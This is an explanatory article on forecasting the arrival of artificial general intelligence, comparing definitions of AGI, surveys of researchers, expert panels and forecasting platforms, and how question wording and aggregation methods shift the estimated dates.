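# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence: expert estimates, missing breakthroughs and the monitoring of progress

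## What would count as the arrival of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental work. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs and pocket calculators, which beat every human at one task but can do nothing else. Researchers, companies and governments want to know when AGI will arrive, and the answers range from claims that it arrived in 2023 to forecasts that it will not arrive this century.

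Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, and some arises because forecasters use "AGI" to mean different things. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* traces the term to a small community of researchers in the 1990s, a low point for the field, who wanted to build thinking machines when colleagues regarded the idea as crazy. Business leaders later adopted the term, and many people now use it for something well above human level, so a forecast of AGI is unclear unless it defines the term clearly.

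### The main definitions

Surveys of researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers using a very demanding definition, under which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", so forecast dates for HLMI from different surveys may refer to quite different machines.

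Grace and colleagues instead asked some of their respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents placed this many decades later than HLMI, although the two sound equivalent, since a job is a bundle of tasks.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has no cost limit or list of occupations, and whether a system qualifies depends heavily on how one reads "most".

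A different approach borrows from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten domains, worth ten points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, seven points for reasoning on new problems, four for working memory, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level ability and that the score does not directly predict how much work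 AI will automate.

Adding up scores from ten domains lets a strength in one offset a weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficiency in one human faculty usually impairs the whole person, and proposes scores that reward evenness. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total from 57 to zero.

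The most exact of the work-based definitions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record on short-term predictions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's spring 2026 wording. A commercially available system must beat the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. However, a note to the same post describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder.

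### One system under five tests

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI built it to use software much as a person does, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs and producing finished documents. The table compares the model with each definition.

| Definition | Standard to beat | Physical work | Cost limit | GPT-6 Astra |
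|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | Counts | Cheaper than people | Fails |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers, in every occupation | Counts | Cheaper than people | Falls far short |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Not stated | None | Arguable |
| Psychometric score | A well-educated adult, in ten mental domains | Excluded | None | No published score; GPT-5 had 57 of 100 |
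| 2026 expert panel | The 90th-percentile professional, in every non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times human cost | Fails |

Astra fails the HLMI test because it cannot do physical tasks such as folding laundry and performing surgery, both of which are on Grace and colleagues' list of skills. It fails the panel's test because that test covers every office profession, and Astra fails if a top-tenth practitioner in even one of them still does better on more than a tenth of the tasks. OpenAI's own definition is less strict. It can be argued that Astra meets it if only computer work counts and "most" means a bare majority, but this is hard to argue if building, nursing and cooking count too.

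The outcome of the psychometric test in *A Definition of AGI* depends on memory. The paper's website still listed GPT-5's score of 57% in August 2026. A later model with perfect marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would reach only 90%.

The definitions would also give different results for systems better than Astra. A system that did all office work superbly at three times a human's wage would meet the expert panel's definition but not count as HLMI, because it would cost more than a human and could do only office work. A machine with the general cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult would score 100 on the psychometric scale, but it might be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems in levels instead of giving a yes or no. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that their paper, including its 2025 update, rates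 the systems of the time as "emerging" AGI, short of "competent" AGI.

### Capability, use and social change

People who share a definition of AGI can still be forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, separates three stages. (Language models wrote most of the study's text, which its human authors directed, checked and revised.) First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms and the public build it into products and daily work. Society changes only after that, in ways that show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

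The gaps between the stages may be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own adoption, so the factory precedent is a weak guide to how long the delay will be. Still, it shows that a computer scientist who expects "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right.

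Most of the definitions above concern the first stage. The expert panel's definition leans towards the second, because it requires commercial availability, which excludes a system that a laboratory keeps to itself. The term "transformative AI" belongs to the third, because it means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Full automation of labour is easy to put in the wrong stage. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question covered only whether machines "could be built" for each occupation, not whether employers would buy them.

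### How to read a date

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to AGI arriving in each future year, and to its never arriving, rather than naming a single year. These probabilities add up to 100%, and people in the field call the distribution a timeline. The running total up to any year is the chance that AGI will have arrived by then, and the median year is the one in which that total reaches 50%.

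One person can therefore believe both "10% by 2030" and "50% by 2045". Together, these estimates imply a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2030, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2045, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. A headline that reads "expert expects AGI in 2045" omits the 10% chance of a very early arrival, which may matter most to someone who has to prepare, and the 50% chance that 2045 will pass without AGI.

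In their survey, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on a curve of probability over time, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve put the chance of HLMI at 10% within nine years and 50% within 45. This kind of average mixes individual uncertainty with disagreement, since it is wide both when every respondent is unsure and when each is confident of a different date.

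Conditions attached to a forecast can mislead too. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The figure of 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying each number by 0.8 puts it back, roughly, and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year of even odds then falls in the late 2050s. (The sum is only approximate, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.)

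### Breakthroughs, scaling and engineering

Many arguments about when AGI will arrive are about what remains to be invented. In these forecasts, a conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible what more computing power, more data and routine engineering would not have delivered. The usual example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time and tended to lose track of what came before. A transformer connects each word directly to the others and processes them in parallel during training, which suits modern chips.

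Scaling means using more computing power ("compute") and more data with broadly the same methods. OpenAI did this in 2020 with GPT-3, which kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many adjustable values. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in the user's request, which GPT-2 did poorly. Such gains follow fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws, which Sarma and colleagues count among the few inputs to AGI forecasting with real predictive value.

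Routine engineering makes a known method more efficient or more reliable. For instance, storing most of a network's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 roughly halves the memory they take up and speeds up training, without changing how the network learns.

The line between breakthroughs and other advances is less firm than the examples suggest, because whether an advance counts as a breakthrough depends on what would have happened without it. Perhaps the older networks would have achieved the same results with vastly more compute. In that case the transformer greatly reduced the compute needed but was not a breakthrough. Nobody can rerun history to check, so two researchers who agree about every past event may still disagree about how many breakthroughs have occurred or how many remain.

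### The claim that AGI is already here

People who say that AGI has arrived mostly mean that AI models can handle a wide range of tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made this argument in 2023, pointing out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word of a text is a special task because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that has mastered it can take on an open-ended range of requests. On this view, generality and level of performance are separate. Unlike a calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

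In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four professors at the University of California San Diego had debated the question for a year, Johnson reports for the university. They argue that today's systems would have satisfied Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. Their reason is that the best systems do much of what clever people do, across many kinds of problem.

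*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply, disputes some of the details but objects mainly to the question, and points out that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a system can show intelligence of a general kind and still be unable to do most jobs, which are what the survey definitions are about. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more pointedly to a strong version of the claim, which uses the well-educated adult as its standard. The systems of 2025 do not meet that standard, because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities and theirs are uneven. This is a good answer to anyone who dates AGI to 2025 or before, but it settles less about the models of late 2026, which the study did not score.

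The companies' statements are looser. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". It concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such announcement of the year. His commercial interest in selling GPUs is an obvious reason for caution. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* observes that Huang offered no definition. Forrester agrees that AGI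 is here, though only just, but it relies on criteria that it wrote in August 2025, before the systems in question existed.

Other experts disagree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who kept the term in use through the 1990s, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another of those researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn from far less reading than a person does. None of the five definitions in the table includes his requirement about how a machine learns.

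It is fair to say that AGI has arrived if the term means breadth of ability. It has not arrived under the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the panel's definition, and these are the definitions for which experts estimated dates in the large surveys.

### Who could certify it

For some years, the definition of AGI had legal force in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the agreement, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when that was, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. According to press reports that Willison cites, the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a purely financial test, under which AGI would exist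 when OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. The announcement did not include the panel's members or criteria. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) published amended terms that do not mention a panel and under which the payments run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer applies, and in September Brockman likewise told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

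No government has taken over the job. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review Brockman cited for Astra is voluntary and disclaims any power to approve a model before release, and that Europe has no pre-release check.

Forecasters still need a rule for when a prediction has come true, so they write their own. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel leaves the decision to a majority of its members. Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus list specific tasks that a machine must perform, because they need questions that can be settled. Sarma and colleagues warn that such lists are narrower than what most people mean by AGI and so easier to satisfy, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than the surveys'.

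## What do experts say about the date, and how have their answers moved?

In the largest surveys, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) even odds of arriving by about 2060, an estimate that barely changed between 2016 and 2022. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers from the same field gave 2047. In spring 2026, a standing panel of experts gave figures that imply a date in the late 2050s for its own version of AGI, while users of a forecasting platform and a gathering of AI safety specialists had both settled on 2033 a few months earlier. Interpreting these dates requires knowing who answered, what they thought they were predicting and how their answers were combined.

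### Early polls, and who was in the room

Polls on human-level machines go back at least to the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected several of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with a larger poll of their own. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, attended by many of the field's leading figures, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Three years later, 21 participants at a conference on AGI gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Little had changed in AI between the two polls that would explain the difference, but the people polled were different.

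In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI meetings, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%, with rates ranging from 65% among the AGI attendees to 10% among the Greek researchers. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

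The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For a 50% chance, the AGI group's median was 2040 and the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050, which is why people usually quote the result as "2040 to 2050". The mean was much later, 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised it. Müller and Bostrom left out answers of "never", which seven people gave for a 50% chance and 28 gave for a 90% chance, so the 2075 figure excludes about a sixth of the respondents.

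Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to Müller and Bostrom's sample. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by citation, while 72 came from the AGI meetings, whose members work on general intelligence because they think it achievable. Those members were also the most likely to reply, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the meetings. The objection is fair, though counting only the highly cited experts moves the date by only about ten years, to 2050.

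### One survey, repeated

A larger and more systematic series began in 2016. Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 authors they could contact from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. To check whether respondents were unusual, the team looked up a random sample of 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. Walsh's survey used an almost identical question and produced medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

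A 2019 survey included some of the 2016 respondents. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that researchers expected many individual milestones sooner than their colleagues had in 2016. However, the team had reworded the definition of HLMI, so the main date can't be compared with the 2016 one.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, next used the original wording in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It sent the survey to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Their answers implied a 50% chance by 2059, revised to 2060 after the team cleaned the data again. AI Impacts described the timeline as eight years shorter than in 2016, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had hardly changed.

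In an October 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, whereas the 2022 respondents had given 2029 and 2060. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies (15%). Each person saw a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 answered the one on HLMI. The team had added four publication venues since the 2022 survey and offered every participant $50. The final version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, gives the same figures.

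The timing of the 13-year drop suggests that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors changed people's minds, since all of them appeared between the two rounds. The wider pool of researchers does not explain the drop, because respondents from the two original conferences held much the same views as everyone else in 2023.

Expectations for particular tasks changed far less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The year by which researchers gave AI even odds of doing each task moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and researchers now expected 15 of those later than respondents had in 2016. Researchers who expect most of the steps at about the same time as before, but the end result 13 years earlier, have probably revised a general impression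 of the field rather than a detailed plan of how it will develop.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. This counts against the idea that enthusiasts or worriers dominate the sample, but it also means that many of the dates are quick guesses by people whose expertise is in something else. Some bias remains in who replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate and that they expect HLMI sooner. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

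The team ran another round in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appears to report the results, and its full title includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". This suggests that estimates moved earlier again, so 2047 is best read as what researchers believed in late 2023.

### From three answers to one curve

The 2047 figure comes from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and then averaging the curves, the same procedure as in 2016. Different choices at each step would have given a different year.

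Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half are given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years, while the other half are given fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and estimate the probabilities. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to the three answers. Its curve starts at zero in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%. One number sets the shape of the climb and another sets how far it stretches into the future, and a computer finds the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers.

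The second step averages the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI will have arrived by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on up to n people, the group's curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and 2047 is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Answers of "never" stay in this calculation, unlike in Müller and Bostrom's, because the team enters them as 100 million years.

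Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 replies in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much these choices matter. Curve fitting can badly misrepresent individual respondents, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors have little effect across the whole sample.

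The forecast also depends on whether the estimates are summarised by their mean or their median. Suppose that three researchers give HLMI a 5%, 20% and 80% chance of arriving by 2040. The median is 20%, but the one high estimate raises the mean to 35%. The actual survey responses are skewed in the same way. Among respondents who gave the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median was 10% and the mean 18%, and at least 15% of them put it at 50% or more. The mean therefore gives a higher probability of early arrival than the median does, but a lower probability for dates in the far future, where a minority of firm sceptics pull it down.

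Adamczewski's preferred version uses medians rather than means and merges the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labour, which researchers expect much later. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches the same probabilities in 2031, 2047 and 2110. He has only moderate confidence that the two questions belong together and very low confidence that medians are better than means, so his curve is no more authoritative than the published one. He is much more confident that any summary should show the spread of answers. On the merged question, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

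### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, new questions every month, whereas one-off surveys reach different people each time. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer alongside the experts.

In the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The previous section combined this with their forecast of when it would arrive if it does, giving a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, but their median year if it happens was 2047, which gives about a 40% chance by then.

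Such conversions can be slightly off, because the two medians may come from different people. For example, three panellists might put the chance of arrival this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance of arrival by 2039, if AGI comes at all, at 25%, 60% and 10%. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 24%, 48% and 5%, and the median of those is 24%. Even with an error of a few percentage points, the typical expert on the panel still thinks AGI is more likely than not this century and unlikely in the next ten years.

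Requiring a majority vote about a product on sale also makes the dates somewhat later, since the vote could easily come a year or more after a company first had such a system running internally.

Superforecasters again expected faster progress than experts on nearer-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the time horizon, the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, counted in skilled-human working time. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. All three groups expected a time horizon of between three and four hours by the end of 2026, up from a record of an hour and a half at the time. Before the round closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a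 preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress had nearly reached a year-end forecast in less than three weeks, which is a reason to treat the panel's spring figures as already somewhat out of date.

The panel's change in opinion is easier to see on a question it has answered twice, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists use a ten-point scale on which electricity, a "technology of the century", is rated 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Because the same people answered both times, the rise reflects changed minds, but it is small for nine months of rapid progress.

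Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI laboratory leaders were warning about. They attribute the variation in the experts' answers about equally to disagreement between experts and to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasting platforms and superforecasters

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Its record on near-term political and economic events is good. Its question on AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI 50 years away. Grace and colleagues cite medians of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. Both dates were two years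 later than in early 2025.

The question resolves as "yes" when a single system meets four conditions, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict in one respect and too lax in another. One condition requires general robotic ability, so an AI that could do every office job might still fail. But no condition tests whether a system can pursue a long project or produce a new scientific idea, so a system that met all four might still be unable to do most remote jobs. Nobody can say which fault matters more until a system comes close to meeting the conditions, so 2033 is hard to translate into a date for any of the definitions used in the surveys.

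Two groups of superforecasters used the same definition of AGI but gave very different forecasts. In 2022, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters in a tournament on existential risks was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety had itself given later dates in 2022, so developments during that year explain part of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely. That may have made them better informed, but people who study AI closely also tend to have thought it important already, and the two explanations cannot be separated here.

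### AI safety specialists and company heads

In February 2026, 59 people answered a poll before a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. The poll defined AGI as a system or collection of systems able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Among the 48 who gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Nearly three-quarters of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035.

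The respondents agree remarkably closely for such an uncertain subject, and much of that agreement probably comes from who attends. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to make a career of preparing for it now, and the organisers chose whom to invite. The definition does not obviously explain the early date, since several respondents said that including physical work made their estimates later, by one to three years in one case. The poll shows what people who work on the risks expect, but it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general expect.

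Company heads gave the earliest dates. According to 80,000 Hours, in January 2025 they were talking of AGI in two to five years, or between early 2027 and early 2030. They shared no definition of AGI and gave no probabilities. Hassabis's estimate of "5 years", made in early 2026, points to about 2031. Such statements help companies raise money and attract staff, and people who thought AGI was distant probably wouldn't have founded these companies. But company heads also see new systems months before anyone else. 80,000 Hours judges that they have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress, and suggests that AGI will come later than they say, though perhaps only by a few years.

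### A reversal in 2025, and another in 2026

Individual forecasts have moved both earlier and later since 2023. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, then later over the following year. Those who moved to later dates included the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Only one of the forecasters moved to an earlier date during 2025. Then, between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

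The people on this short list follow AI news closely, so their forecasts show changes of mood that a survey every year or two would miss. Swings of a year or two in each direction suggest that a single revision deserves little weight. The fall since 2020 is much larger, with the expected wait on Metaculus shrinking from 50 years to about seven.

### The chance within ten years

The table shows each group's forecast for ten years ahead, or for the nearest period with a published figure. Two of the rows look inconsistent. The 2023 researchers gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, which requires machines to do everything, including physical work, while the 2026 panel gave a lower chance by 2036 for office work alone. The figures differ partly because the 2023 figure is a mean, raised by a confident minority, while the panel's comes from medians. Among the 2023 researchers asked directly about the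 chance within ten years, the median answer was 10%.

| Group | Asked | What has to arrive | Chance within about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees, Greek AI researchers and highly cited authors | 2012–13 | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 10% by 2022 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 10% by 2025 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 10% by 2029 |
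| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | Metaculus's four conditions, including robotics | Below 25% (25% by 2048) |
| Samotsvety superforecasters | 2023 | Metaculus's four conditions | 28% by 2030 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 20% by 2031 |
| Heads of AI companies | January 2025 | AGI, with no shared definition | No probability; "two to five years" |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Metaculus's four conditions | Above 50% (50% by 2033) |
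| AI safety specialists | February 2026 | Over 90% of 2025 jobs, physical ones included | Above 50% (median year 2033) |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | Below 20% (about 20% by 2039) |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same as for the expert panel | No ten-year figure; about 40% by 2047 |

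## Why do informed people give such different probabilities for the next decade?

Much of the spread in AGI forecasts comes from how people word the question. In one survey, two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart. A forecaster's field and employer seem to matter much less, at least among members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how AI will develop, above all whether today's methods can lead to AGI.

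### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, even odds of arriving by 2047. They gave full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, even odds by 2116. Machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than 60 years in the 2016 survey and one of 104 years in the 2022 survey.

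The survey assigned its questions at random, so differences in temperament between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those asked about labour may have allowed for a war or a collapse. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks. Or they may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although both questions were limited to what was feasible.

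The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all labour, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, which is weak evidence against the idea that physical work explains the gap. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

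The wording also affects forecasts for the near future. In the same survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation of labour by 2037. A journalist could therefore accurately report that researchers saw a 10% chance of machines outdoing people at everything within either four years or 14, depending on which question the journalist cited.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

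The wording of the question also affects estimates when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away. The other half were given fixed periods and asked how likely HLMI was within each one. They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2057, 34 years away.

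One guess at the reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that HLMI is coming and only the date is in doubt, whereas asking about the next ten years makes it easy to give a very low number. The effect also appeared in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two sets of answers that differ by 17 years.

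Changes in forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the forecast dates, provided the question wording stays the same. Even the 34-year answer from 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year answer from 2022, so the question format did not cause the move towards earlier dates.

Wording effects can be far larger when people have little information. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Those who first saw examples of other low-probability events gave much lower estimates, and answers to the different versions of the question differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are more used to numbers and know the subject better.

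### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert put the chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario at 23%, and a "slow" one at 28%. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, describes the rapid scenario as a world in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer.

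*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the survey as asking "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The panelists were therefore predicting how votes would divide, which can differ a good deal from the chance that a scenario comes true.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that the institute had mixed up three questions. The report's text gave the chance of rapid progress, a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the survey asked what share of panellists would choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. She should then put the chance of a "rapid"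 verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Her best estimate of the share of votes also depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, it is a little over a third of the panel under the institute's rule, which penalises squared errors, and about a fifth under a rule that penalises absolute errors.

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey with three and a half pages of scenario descriptions. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had misread the question. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast about "rapid progress" in 2030 without an agreed way of deciding whether it happened. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but we still don't know what each respondent had in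 mind, so the 23% is poor evidence of what experts believed about 2030.

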